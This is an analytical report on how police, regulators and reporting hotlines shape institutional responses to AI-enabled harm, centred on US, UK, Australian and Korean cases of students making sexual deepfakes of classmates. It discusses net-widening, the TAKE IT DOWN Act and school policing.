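# How Police, Regulators and Reporting Hotlines Shape Institutional Responses to AI-Enabled Harm

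## From a harmful act to an official case

Schools, employers, online platforms and AI companies eventually learn of AI-enabled harm, which is harm that a person does with an AI system or that an AI system does in use or during testing. They then have to decide whether to deal with the matter themselves or refer it to someone with the power to investigate or punish. The routes for these referrals are called enforcement channels, and they include police officers who work inside schools, regulators and reporting hotlines. Sociologists and criminologists have spent half a century studying how such channels affect the decision, mostly in juvenile justice, school discipline and child protection. AI cases are newer, and there is less evidence on them.

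Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy uses an image generator to turn a classmate's yearbook photograph into a nude picture, then posts it in a group chat. The picture is a sexual deepfake, an AI-made sexual image of a real person who did not consent to it. A teacher who hears of it might talk to the boy and have him apologise, or the head might suspend him. The girl's parents might go to the police, and a prosecutor might charge him. Or someone might complain about the company behind the image generator, and a regulator would open a file on the company that barely mentions the boy. Real cases do reach the police. Two boys in Edmonton face charges over exploitative AI images of girls at a school there, according to The Canadian Press' *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school created* (2026). News4teachers' *Schüler produzieren und verbreiten KI-Nacktbilder von Mitschülerinnen*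 (2026) describes a German case in which the school's leadership called in the police over nude images of pupils.

The talk and the apology are informal handling, which leaves no police, court or regulatory record. The charge and the regulator's file are formal handling, which creates an official record and allows an outside authority to impose a sanction. By this definition, a suspension that stays in the school's own files is informal, even if it is harsh.

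The seriousness of the act explains part of the difference between these outcomes. The rest is harder to explain, and it raises the question of what changes when a reporting channel becomes accessible but the act, the law and the people stay the same.

### Five decisions between the act and the record

A harmful act becomes an official case through the actions of several people, who notice it, name it, choose who will handle it, record it and impose a response. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) made a similar point about lawsuits in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, arguing that disputes are social constructs and that researchers who count them as if they were things will make mistakes. At each stage, a different person usually has discretion, the freedom to choose among permissible courses of action.

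No one is responsible for noticing a harmful act. The girl may find the picture herself, or a pupil in the chat may see it and keep quiet. On a platform, the engineer who configures an image scanner decides in advance which pictures will come to anyone's attention. Staff can also fail to recognize a problem they have seen. Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reported survey data showing that many educators knew little about the risk of deepfakes.

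Naming turns a vague unease into something specific, so the same picture might be called a prank, bullying, sexual harassment or child sexual abuse material. Gubrium and Holstein's *Turning Troubles into Problems* (2014) separates ordinary "troubles", which people live with and talk about loosely, from "problems", which professionals have defined and can respond to. The idea goes back to Robert Emerson and Sheldon Messinger's "The Micro-Politics of Trouble" (1977), which argued that a trouble is usually unclear at first, even to the people who have it, and becomes defined through attempts to fix it. The Japanese education researcher Umeda, in *生徒間「トラブル」とは何か？* ("What is trouble among pupils?", 2021), applies this to quarrels in school. Most never become "bullying" or anything else with a name, because the pupils settle them or stop minding. The available remedy therefore helps determine what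 a trouble is called. The boy is treated as having a problem with empathy or impulse control if the obvious next step is the school counsellor, but as having committed an offence if it is the police officer by the front door.

Whether a harmful act is referred depends on who is chosen to handle it. A head teacher may believe that this choice belongs to the school, but the girl's parents can telephone the police without asking. Most people with a grievance do not take it to any authority. In *Responding to Roommate Troubles*, Emerson (2008) analysed 184 first-person accounts of friction between American college roommates and found that they handled most of it themselves by working around the other person, complaining, or withdrawing into hostility. They generally considered college officials, apartment managers and the police inappropriate or too remote. The exception was campus housing, where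 residential staff were close by and a student had been in contact with them in 20 of 61 cases. This is only weak evidence that people are more likely to involve officials who are close by, because the study used a convenience sample and campus housing differs from private flats in more than the presence of staff.

Deciding whether to record an incident is one of the most discretionary steps in the process, although it looks like clerical work. Donald Black's 1970 article on how crime rates come about drew on observers who had accompanied American patrol officers. Officers were more likely to write an official report when the offence was serious, but also when the complainant wanted formal action, treated the officer with respect, or did not know the suspect. In *Florence Nightingale in Pursuit of Willie Sutton*, a 1974 essay on what police are for, the sociologist Egon Bittner observed that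 departments recorded what a patrol officer did only when the officer made an arrest, so they had no record of anything the officer had settled by talking.

The next stage is the response, where the discretion of a head teacher, prosecutor or judge is most visible. Even here, the official label can mislead. In Bittner's example, officers arrest people at a backyard dice game for gambling. They acted because of something about the situation that the charge does not mention, and they used the gambling charge because it was available. On this account, a charge justifies an arrest but is not the reason for it. The same could be true of AI cases, so anyone who reads "possession of child sexual abuse material" on a fifteen-year-old's file should ask what situation the adults were trying to bring under control.

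### What a channel changes

An accessible channel can affect these stages by detecting more acts, making referral easier, making people blameworthy for failing to refer, and redescribing the act in its own categories.

Detection is the simplest way for a harmful act to become an official case. An officer in a corridor or a scanner on a server finds acts that nobody has complained about. What they find depends on where they look. *How the Public Became the Caller* (Gillooly and Thacher, 2024) recounts from archival records that American police mostly walked beats before the telephone, and that drunkenness and disorderly conduct filled the arrest dockets because those are what an officer encounters on the street. Serious crime seldom happens in front of a patrol. Bittner cites a calculation from Los Angeles that an individual officer could expect a chance to detect a burglary at most once in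 three months, and a robbery at most once in 14 years. More patrols therefore mainly detect offenses that are common and visible. Software has a similar limitation, since it finds what its makers set it to find.

The history is richest on how the effort of reporting affects what people report. When police forces began to put radios in cars around 1930, their leaders expected the public to use the new system to report burglars who were still in the house. In 1932 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department ran a trial and logged its first 105 radio runs. Gillooly and Thacher examined the log and found that nearly a quarter of the runs were for "disturbances" such as loud parties, three were for troublesome dogs, and one was for a plane crash. Only 20 involved anything like the crimes the planners had in mind, and two ended in an arrest. A 1936 survey asked several large cities whether radio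 increased the number of calls, and all of them said it did. Los Angeles explained that "many people will call on matters that they would otherwise ignore". The survey collected opinions rather than before-and-after counts, but its results went against the interests of the radio advocates who had commissioned it to calm fears of extra work.

The radio was only part of the cause. At first, precinct commanders took the calls and often put other station business ahead of what callers wanted. Departments later moved the work to central rooms staffed by civilians, who lacked both the authority and the local knowledge to turn callers away. Easy contact and weak screening together produced the result, but a hotline's designer can set them separately, so that the hotline takes every call and passes on only some.

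In Bittner's theory, only the police have the authority to impose a solution on the spot without yielding to opposition. People therefore call them about anything that seems wrong and needs somebody to act at once, whether or not it is a crime. A patrol officer will abandon a traffic post to chase an assailant or pull someone from a river, but will hardly react to a board of directors plotting to defraud investors. Callers largely decide what qualifies. In a noise complaint, the volume matters less than the neighbours' insistence that the situation has become critical. Bittner adds that the officer's readiness to come itself "rounds out the emergency character of the need", so a matter becomes urgent partly because somebody will treat it that way. This suggests that police will hear about some AI-enabled harms much more readily than others. A nude picture spreading through a school tonight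 fits the police channel well, but a scoring system that wrongly turns down loan applicants month after month creates no moment when anyone would think of calling. If no regulator takes such complaints, the harm may never become a case.

Once a reporting hotline exists, a teacher who handles a harmful act by talking to the pupil has also decided not to call it, and will be asked why if things go badly. Without any such channel, the talk would have been all the teacher could do. Thirteen students and 18 of their parents are suing a Pennsylvania private school on this ground, alleging that it failed to report or properly investigate a tip about AI-made nude images, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). A needless referral harms the accused pupil and the family much more than the teacher, while a missed one can end the teacher's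 career. People in that position will probably refer when in doubt, even if they privately think a talk would be enough. Laws that require certain professionals to report turn this pressure into a legal duty, but it exists without them.

Redescription is the least obvious of the four. Emerson and Messinger used the term "troubleshooters" for outsiders who step into a trouble, meaning officials such as police officers, doctors and counsellors. In Umeda's account of their argument, a troubleshooter has to decide whether the trouble is a conflict between two parties, who then deserve an even hearing, or the wrongdoing of one, in which case the troubleshooter takes a side. That decision depends on the claims each party can make on the other, the troubleshooter's professional theories and power over the parties, and whether the person who brought the matter was asking for help or reporting misconduct.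 The last factor bears directly on AI reporting systems, because an online form headed "Report a violation" classes every submission as a report of misconduct before the user types anything.

Courts narrow the dispute further. Miller and Holstein (1993), in *Disputing in Organizations*, describe how people must recast a broad conflict as a few limited and provable claims about who did what once it reaches a legal hearing. In the group chat example, there may have been a break-up, a dare and months of spite on both sides. The police will want to know who made the file, who sent it and how old the girl is. A regulator will want to know what safeguards the image generator had. Neither set of questions is wrong, but each leaves out most of what the two families would say happened.

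The new description can also be overturned. Umeda retells a case that the sociologist Takayoshi Doi studied, in which a pupil attacked a teacher. The school and police treated it as an assault with an offender and a victim. Staff at the residential home where the boy lived objected, and attention moved to how the teacher had been treating pupils, until the assault became a "school problem". The home had enough standing to press its version, but a fifteen-year-old without such an ally probably would not.

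All four mechanisms concern the channel, but Black's later work offers a serious rival explanation for why people turn to law. In *The Behavior of Law* (1976), Black proposed that law, by which he meant control by government, grows where other kinds of social control are weak, and that people use it less against intimates than against more distant people. On this account, a school where the families know one another would call the police less often over an identical picture, whatever channels it had. If a school lays off its counsellors in the same year that it signs up to a hotline, referrals may rise for either reason, and comparing the years before and after cannot separate the two. Emerson objects that Black starts with conduct that people already regard as undesirable, and so leaves out how they came to regard it that way. The objection is fair, and because naming depends partly on which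 remedies are near, both accounts may be true.

### Where the idea of net-widening comes from

The fullest test of what happens when a new channel opens came from a reform meant to shrink the official system. In the 1960s many American and British reformers believed that courts and reformatories made young offenders worse, partly because an official label stayed with them. National commissions in the United States recommended diversion programmes, which take a case out of prosecution, often on conditions, and Congress adopted the idea in the Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention Act of 1974. *New Call for Assessing the Effects of 21st Century Juvenile Diversion* describes a diversion "explosion" across the country in those years and the doubts researchers soon raised, starting with what "diversion" meant.

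The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the best-known statement of the doubt in *The Punitive City* (1979). He wrote that police had always been able to let a juvenile go, perhaps with a warning, as they did in most encounters, or process him formally. Diversion programmes gave them a third option, meant for boys they would otherwise have taken to court, but officers could also use it for boys they would otherwise have sent home. A survey of eleven Californian projects suggested that only 51 percent of clients would otherwise have gone to court, and that the rest got more official attention than they would have had without the programme. In the words of another evaluation that Cohen quotes, the meaning of "diversion" had moved from "diversion from" to "referral to".

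Cohen used "widening the net" to describe bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed outside the system, and "thinning the mesh" to describe intervening more with people already inside it. Cohen also saw that good intentions would not prevent either effect, because the kinder a programme looks, the easier it is to send someone there. A judge who is reluctant either to use the reformatory or to do nothing will welcome the option. According to *Criminal Sentencing Revisited*, Ewick's 1988 review of Cohen's 1985 book on the subject, Cohen later attributed much of the growth to professionals' appetite for classifying people, since each new category needs someone to fill it.

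Net-widening has since become the general name for growth in the number of people under official control when a new programme or channel takes in cases that would otherwise have been dropped or handled informally. Prichard (2010), in *Net-widening and the diversion of young people from court*, describes a test for it, which is to add court appearances to diversions and see whether the total has risen. Suppose a police force deals with 100 boys a year, sending 70 home and 30 to court. A diversion programme opens, and the next year the force sends 45 home, 30 to the programme and 25 to court. Prosecutions have fallen by a sixth, but the number of boys under official control has risen from 30 to 55. If the cases are otherwise alike, the programme kept only five of its 30 boys out of court.

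In a 1981 article, James Austin and Barry Krisberg sorted such effects into three kinds, and their distinction is the most useful one for designing a response to AI-enabled harm.

- **Wider nets** reach more people. A school that used to give a first-time maker of a deepfake a talking-to now sends him on a police-run course.
- **Stronger nets** hold the same people more tightly. A boy who would have gone to court and got a warning now gets six months of supervision with checks on his phone, and goes back to court if he misses a session.
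- **Different nets** move authority to another body. A court hands its deepfake cases to a counselling agency that has its own rules, keeps its own files and answers to nobody the boy's parents can appeal to.

A single reform can have all of these effects at once, but Prichard's calculation counts people, so it measures only the first. Critics, notably Maeve McMahon, dispute how often the figures in this literature show widening.

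### When informal handling is the error

Net-widening is a descriptive term, and a wider net is sometimes appropriate. Whether it is depends on what used to happen to the cases it now takes in. Cohen attacked the reforms but also recognised the opposite failure, in which a retreat from formal control can turn into "benign neglect" and leave people to fend for themselves.

Some tasks require an outside authority. Bittner noticed that when social workers call the police, they want help their own profession cannot give, because someone has to be able to insist. Thacher makes the related argument in *Shrinking the Police Footprint* that police end up with the crises other institutions cannot handle adequately on their own, and that this work is hard to reassign. A head teacher can confiscate a phone for the afternoon, but it usually takes someone with legal powers to search it, obtain account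 records from a messaging service, and find out who else has the pictures.

The families in the Lancaster lawsuit describe what may happen when a case stays with people who lack those powers or do not use them. Their complaint, as reported by Bot Mutiny, alleges that an anonymous tip reached the school in November 2023 and that two boys were still making images in May 2024. In all there were about 350 pictures of at least 59 girls, taken from yearbooks, social media and video calls. In March 2026 both boys pleaded guilty to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children and to criminal conspiracy. No court has ruled on the school's conduct, and nobody can know whether calling the police in the first week would have stopped the boys. But if the allegations are true, the school was warned about six months before the last images were made, and no one with the power to search a phone or an account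 was looking for them.

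## Tracing where a case can go: sexual deepfakes made by students

The first task in designing a response to AI-enabled harm is to list every place a case can go. An institution that has considered only suspension and the police will use only those, and may first learn of the other routes from a parent's lawyer. Sexual deepfakes that students make of classmates are a useful example because reporters, researchers and sheriffs have described a number of cases in detail. In the United States, the people involved have six routes open to them.

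| Route | Who opens it | What it can do | How fast | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School discipline | A pupil, parent or teacher who tells the head | Question pupils, keep them apart, suspend or expel | Same day to a few weeks | The school's own file |
| Child protection | Anyone, though often a teacher with a duty to report | Check on the children's safety, arrange support, alert the police | Days to weeks | An agency file |
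| Police | The school, a family or a hotline | Search phones with a warrant, demand data from platforms, bring charges | Weeks to months | A police file and perhaps a juvenile court record |
| Platform removal | The person in the picture, or someone acting for them | Delete the picture and known copies | 48 hours by law | The company's log |
| Regulator | A victim whose request a platform ignored | Warn or fine the company | No deadline | A file on the company |
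| Civil suit | A victim's family, with a lawyer | Win damages, usually from the school | Years | A court file |

Only platform removal has a legal deadline. The times for schools, police and courts reflect what families in Louisiana and Pennsylvania went through.

A girl's parents can write to the school, call the police and ask Snapchat to delete the picture on the same evening, and one of these requests can lead to another report without anyone intending it. US platforms must report the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find to the CyberTipline, the national hotline for it, so a removal request about a fifteen-year-old may end up reaching the police. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms do report the CSAM they discover but don't systematically try to determine whether it was made with AI. That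 job falls to the hotline's staff and the police. A fake that a pupil made of a classmate can therefore arrive in the same queue as photographs of actual abuse, with nothing to identify it as AI-generated.

Child protection agencies are an awkward fit for these cases because they exist mainly to deal with parents and carers who harm children, not classmates. Civil suits tend to come last and to target the school. *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026) describes a suit that two young women brought against a Utah school district in October 2026, alleging that a principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives". The Lancaster families' suit, reported in *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students* (O'Brien, 2026), came more than two years after the pictures began to circulate. A suit that late cannot stop a picture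 from spreading, but it can affect the next case, because a school head who has read about it will be more nervous about keeping quiet.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress added to two of these routes in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to post intimate images of people without their consent and required platforms to remove such images. The crime covers AI-made images of real people and carries up to two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult, or three for a minor. For a fake image of a minor, prosecutors must also prove that the poster meant to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the minor, or to arouse someone sexually.

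The Act makes it a crime to publish the picture, so a boy who makes one and keeps it on his phone has not committed that offence, although he may have broken older laws on CSAM. Federal law generally leaves cases against children to state juvenile courts, so a student who posts a fake is much more likely to face a state charge than a federal one. For schools, the Act's removal duty is probably more useful than its criminal offence.

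That duty took effect a year later. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of receiving a valid request or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The requester must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual and give contact details, as The National Law Review explains. If the platform leaves the image up, the requester can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

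The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints the same day. The site takes complaints about platforms that ignored a request and about those that offer no way to make one. In September the agency published advice to the public, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, because the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC wrote that the letters did "not reflect a formal determination" that a company had broken the law. These early steps don't show how often platforms meet the 48-hour deadline.

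A girl can use the removal route without proving who made the picture, so she can get it deleted while the adults are still arguing about the boy. But she has to be able to locate it. In two of the best-documented cases, the girls had never seen the images of themselves, which other pupils had described to them. If a boy sends a picture by disappearing message or shows it on his phone at the back of a bus, she has nothing to put on the form. A 48-hour wait for removal is also long in a school, where a rumour can reach everyone within a morning.

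In Britain, children can use a service called Report Remove to try to get nude or sexual images of themselves taken offline. Since 2025 they have been able to mark an image as a suspected fake. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to get CSAM taken offline, says in *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* that 397 reports included at least one suspected fake in the whole of 2025, and 420 did in the first half of 2026. Some of the images fell short of the criminal threshold, so children are using the service in some cases that the police could not take.

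### What schools do when they have the choice

The broadest study of how American institutions handle these cases is Stanford's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). It draws on 52 interviews held between June 2024 and February 2025 and on documents obtained from four school districts through public records requests. It reports that most schools neither talked to students about nudify apps nor trained staff to handle an incident. When incidents occurred, schools sometimes told the authorities late. Some staff did not know whether the reporting law covered fakes, and some respondents suspected that schools wanted to keep the incidents quiet.

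The researchers could not say how common incidents were. Some respondents believed there were many, and others had not heard of any. Few schools may have dealt with a case, or schools may have handled cases internally and told nobody. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a later survey of 1,314 American teenagers, in which nearly one in five had made sexualised AI images or knew someone who had. That result makes the second explanation look more likely. Criminal charges against students appeared rare.

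The Stanford researchers could not get any school leaders to talk to them, and only one of their 52 respondents was a teacher. The others included charity staff, platform employees, trainers, academics, police officers and legislators. People in those jobs probably hear more about the cases that schools mishandled than about those they settled well. The four districts had also already been in the news. So the study is good evidence that schools can fail in these ways, but weaker evidence that most do.

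Its finding on legislation is firmer, because the researchers read the laws and spoke to people who had written some of them. Dozens of states had passed laws against AI-made CSAM, but few of them accounted for the possibility that the offender might be a child. Legislators and their staff talked about prosecutors who had been unable to bring charges, and about constituents whose daughters were victims. Some conceded that they had not really thought about child offenders and did not know what should happen to them. A fourteen-year-old may therefore be charged with an offence that legislators designed for adult men. Similarly, officers arrested Bittner's dice players for gambling because that charge was available.

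Wei, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this*, interviewed 17 American middle and high school teachers in ten states in the summer of 2024. None knew of a case at their own school, but 16 thought their school would suspend or expel a pupil who made a sexual deepfake, or send the pupil to an alternative school, a separate disciplinary programme. The teachers said they would report a case to administrators, the police or social services. They were often unclear about how these differed, and generally preferred to tell as many of them as possible. One said, "it's not my job to investigate. It's my job to report." Teachers whose school had its own police officer said they would tell that officer.

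The teachers disagreed about what should happen next. Some wanted pupils to fear prison or a place on the sex offender register. Others thought that suspension did not work and that expulsion took away what a troubled pupil needed most. Three taught in schools that already used restorative justice, in which the person who did harm meets those affected and tries to repair it. But two of the three doubted that it suited sexual deepfakes, because nobody can undo the harm and the meeting might hurt the victim again. One teacher worried that leniency could harm the boy himself, because a pupil who has had only talks and mild punishments may make a deepfake, get arrested and truthfully say he had no idea that could happen.

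These teachers were eager to report, whereas Stanford described schools that reported late. The difference may arise because the teachers were imagining a case, and people often imagine themselves acting faster in a crisis than they would. Another possible reason is that the head decides whether to report outside the school. Many of the teachers said the matter would be out of their hands once they had told an administrator, and one expected administrators to call the police "eventually". Training staff to tell an administrator will not do much if the head has no rule for reporting cases outside the school.

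Schools under the same criminal law can also respond in opposite ways. For *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda (2026) spoke to six teachers and four students from eight British schools. One teacher, whom the researchers call Miranda, described "a very clear policy of referring that straight to the police", and expected permanent exclusion for a pupil who made a deepfake of a teacher. Alan, a principal, had dealt with several incidents by suspending pupils, taking away their social time and talking at length with them and their parents. He had never permanently excluded anyone for distributing a deepfake. Cindy, an assistant head in Wales, thought her staff handled such incidents better than police officers, who could seem "a little bit scary and a little bit shouty" to anxious children.

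Ten interviewees are too few to show how many schools resemble Miranda's or Alan's. But their accounts suggest that neither the law nor the seriousness of the picture determines where a case goes. Another teacher, Caroline, described inconsistency within a single school, which expelled pupils over deepfakes of girls but only talked to boys who had taken a real photograph of another boy in the toilet and threatened to send it round.

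### Louisiana, where the school and the sheriff chose opposite targets

At about seven in the morning on 26 August 2025, three girls went to the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, because boys were reportedly sharing AI-made nude pictures of girls at the school. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) give the fullest account of the day in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*. A sheriff's deputy stationed at the school searched social media and found nothing, because the boys were using Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after someone views them. No pupil admitted anything, and the principal, who later told a hearing that "kids lie a lot", doubted that the pictures existed.

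One of the girls, aged 13, asked to call her father and says staff refused. She texted her sister, "It's not getting handled." That afternoon the boy she suspected got on the same school bus and showed the images to a friend. She slapped him, hit him again, and asked aloud why she was the only one doing this. After two classmates joined in, she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him.

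Somebody filmed the fight and posted it on Facebook, where viewers demanded punishment for the attackers. Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (2025), a joint statement by the sheriff and the school district, describes what followed. Detectives and school officers responded to the video by taking statements and obtaining search warrants for phones and social media accounts. In the process they found AI-made nude images of eight girls at the school and two adults, and the criminal investigation turned to the images only then. The girls had reported the images on the morning of the fight without result, and investigators confirmed their report only after the video led to the warrants.

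The school then sent the girl to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days. But the sheriff declined to charge her, citing the "totality of the circumstances", and on 15 September charged a boy with ten counts of unlawful dissemination of AI-made images, according to the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). The girl's disciplinary hearing was the same day, and the panel expelled her. In December the sheriff brought identical charges against a second boy. Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *AP report* that the state senator who wrote the law believed the prosecution was the first under it.

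The girl was out of her school for more than ten weeks. She stopped doing her assignments, and her father got her into therapy for depression and anxiety. In November the school board overruled the district and let her return at once, on probation until the end of January. The district, citing federal privacy law, has not said whether it disciplined the boys. The girl's lawyer does not know of any discipline.

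According to the joint statement, the responses differed because each body has its own authority and legal standard. A school decides whether a pupil broke its rules, while a sheriff investigates whether someone committed a crime. The two also had different evidence when they acted. The fight was on video within hours, and any principal could see that it broke a rule. The pictures were a rumour until someone with a warrant searched a phone. Institutions that act first on the misconduct they can see will tend to punish a victim who loses her temper before they punish the boy who provoked her.

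The deputy's presence made little difference on that first day. He was close enough to be told, but without a warrant or a phone to examine, he knew no more than the principal did. The expulsion counts as informal handling because it created no police or court record, but it kept a child out of her school for most of the autumn.

Much of the public account comes from the girl's family and lawyers. The superintendent called it "one-sided" and said the district had followed its procedures. According to CBS News, the family plans a federal lawsuit, and the district denies that the school failed to respond. Nobody disputes that the girl stomped on a boy. The superintendent told the board that people "can be both victims and perpetrators", which is fair, but the only publicly known school discipline was for her role as a perpetrator. The case was still moving through the legislature in March 2026,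 when *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) reported on two bills that followed it.

### Council Rock and Radnor, where parents said schools did too little

Two Pennsylvania districts show that calling the police quickly does not guarantee a thorough investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* gives the parents' accounts of both cases and the districts' replies.

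At a middle school in the Council Rock district, boys told the principal about the images on 14 March 2025. According to parents, the principal met the accused boy and his father, and the school did not contact the police until five days after the report. A mother who heard about the pictures from her daughter called the school and learned that the principal had a list of parents to call but had not yet called them. The police demanded data from Snapchat, which included the images and revealed a second boy nobody had known about and, by the parents' count, a total of 11 victims. According to the local news report *Student Charged After Allegedly Using AI For Making Inappropriate Images* (2025), the first charge came in July, about four months after the boys told the principal. Police eventually charged both accused boys. Parents said that a juvenile court found both delinquent, the equivalent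 of a guilty verdict, and that the district moved them to another school only after a lawyer sent formal letters.

Radnor's school district did what the Council Rock parents had wanted. Five girls heard on 2 December 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them, and their parents wrote to the school the next morning. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the same day it spoke with families. The boy had bought the app in Apple's App Store, and 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes messages in which he told friends he had spent $250 on it. By the time police looked at his phone, the app was gone and the videos were not there, so only records from the app's maker or a social media company could establish what he made. Parents say officers told them that the boy had admitted to making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis,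 and that police had not demanded those records.

The police charged him with harassment. A week before the charge became public, the district had sent families a message, co-signed by the police, saying that a student had used an app to make classmates "appear to move and dance" and that no evidence showed "anything inappropriate". Parents found the two announcements hard to reconcile. They also complained that the district had not opened its own sexual harassment inquiry and had treated the matter as off-campus.

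In April 2026 Radnor's school board banned the use of AI to make sexualised images of another person and classed it as sexual harassment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the new policy would have changed the handling of the December case, because the district had not yet said when it could act on what pupils do at home. This leaves a large gap in the school route, since pupils can make these images at home and the girls still face the consequences at school.

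Parents supplied most of the detail in both cases, and the police in both places declined to comment or did not respond. Council Rock said that the investigation began promptly once it had notified the police, and Radnor said that it had offered the girls continuing support. How quickly each school called the police does not easily explain the difference in outcomes. The case at the slower school produced the images, the number of victims and a second suspect because investigators there went to the platform. A response plan that consists only of calling the police omits the most important request, which is to preserve and obtain the platform's data before it disappears.

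### For and against police action

Victims' families want the police involved partly because only the police can find out what happened. A girl who doesn't know whether a picture exists, what it shows or who has it will keep wondering whether the people she passes have seen it. Investigators answered some of those questions through warrants in Louisiana and a data demand in Council Rock. Families also fear delay, because every day the school spends on its own inquiry gives a boy time to delete evidence.

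Another of their reasons is that a charge is an official statement that the girl was telling the truth, which matters a lot after a principal has called the story a rumour. The police also have authority over what pupils do at home, where a school's authority is uncertain. Some respondents in the Stanford study rejected the idea of "kids making bad decisions". One legislator favoured criminal punishment because the conduct was adult.

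One argument against prosecuting children is that a single charge covers very different offenders. Pfefferkorn heard of pupils who thought the pictures were funny, pupils who were bullying someone, and pupils who made images on a large scale or used them for extortion. Several respondents also stressed that adolescents do not fully grasp consequences and may assume an app from a mainstream store is legal to use. The argument that pupils don't know better is the weaker of the two, since Pfefferkorn also cites a study in which a large majority of under-18s knew that making deepfake nudes of other children was illegal. Pfefferkorn adds that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries, and prefers behavioural help, including counselling instead of charges.

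Another objection to punishment is that it may discourage reporting. Ringrose and colleagues cite bullying research in which zero-tolerance rules led young people to report less. In Council Rock, boys were the first to tell the principal. They might have hesitated if they had expected a classmate to end up in court, although nobody has tested this for deepfakes.

Much of what the families want requires an investigation, but some of it doesn't require a conviction. Detectives can recover the pictures, count the victims and trace the copies even if a prosecutor later decides against charges. But a head who calls the police gives up control over whether the student is charged, and in a state whose law did not anticipate child offenders, the prosecutor may have few options between a serious charge and nothing. I expect heads would hesitate less if a milder outcome were available. On present evidence,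 there is a good case for an early police request to preserve data whenever pupils name a suspect and the pictures cannot be found. The case for charging by default is much weaker. None of the interview studies followed both students who were charged and students who were not, so we cannot tell from them which group was more likely to do it again.

### Countries with different main channels

Australia relies heavily on a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety takes complaints directly from people shown in intimate images, including altered and AI-made ones, and can order removal within 24 hours, with civil penalties for refusal. It can act against the person who posted an image as well as the platform. In September 2025, in a case brought by eSafety, the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women.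 A regulator like this can get a pupil's picture taken down without anyone having to treat the boy who made it as a criminal. The police still have a role, and in June 2025 eSafety urged schools to report deepfake incidents to them.

In South Korea, the police led the response. After journalists exposed Telegram chatrooms that sorted sexual deepfakes by the victim's school, the National Police Agency began a seven-month campaign in August 2024. Legislators also made it a crime to possess or watch such images. The agency announced in April 2025 that the campaign had caught 963 suspects, of whom 669, or about seven in ten, were teenagers. The campaign brought far more teenagers into the criminal system, but their share of suspects stayed roughly the same. In 2023, Korean police had counted 91 teenagers among 120 suspects in deepfake cases, or about three quarters.

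Schools in England handle these cases first through safeguarding, the system for protecting pupils from harm. From September 2026, according to Schools Week, national guidance requires schools to treat AI-made sexual images of children as a safeguarding incident, as they already did with real photographs. A trained member of staff assesses the risk to everyone involved, including the boy, and decides whether to bring in social services or the police. The images remain illegal, as the IWF reminds professionals in its guidance for England, so a safeguarding case is also a potential criminal case. Ringrose and colleagues did at least some of their interviews in 2025, before this guidance took effect. If the guidance works, a later study should find Miranda's school and Alan's responding more similarly.

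The figures from the three countries can't be used to rank them because they measure different things. Korean police count suspects, eSafety counts complaints, and much of what English schools do stays in their own files. The share of teenagers among Korean suspects is also hard to interpret. Teenagers may make most of the deepfakes, or they may just be easier to catch, because their victims know them and they hide their tracks badly. The law differs too, as England can prosecute a child of ten, while South Korea does not punish anyone under fourteen as a criminal.

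A change within one country would be a better test than a comparison between countries, and England's guidance at least has a clear starting date. Researchers could compare the same schools' referrals to police before and after September 2026. They would have to allow for a recent Act of Parliament on AI-made abuse images and for a year of news coverage that may have changed what pupils do and what teachers notice.

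## Deciding whether to station police inside the institution

The Louisiana school where girls reported fake nude pictures already had a deputy in the building. Only 1 percent of American schools had police stationed in them in 1976, according to Crosse, Gottfredson and colleagues (2020), in *Investigator-Initiated Research*. By the 2017–18 school year, about half of public schools had a school resource officer (SRO), a sworn police officer assigned to work in a school, on the grounds at least once a week. School policing is therefore the closest thing to a large test of what happens when an institution has law enforcement on site.

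School boards often hire officers in the hope of preventing shootings, while critics fear that officers turn ordinary misbehaviour into crime. In the best evidence, officers seem to prevent some fights but not gun incidents. After officers arrive, schools suspend and expel many more pupils and refer somewhat more to the police, which partly supports the critics.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

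Schools with officers tend to record more offences and arrests than schools without them, but this is weak evidence that officers cause the difference, because troubled schools may be more likely to ask for police. *Testing the School-to-Prison Pipeline* (Owens, 2017) found that an earlier round of federal grants for school officers went to police agencies that already had higher crime rates, both in and out of school.

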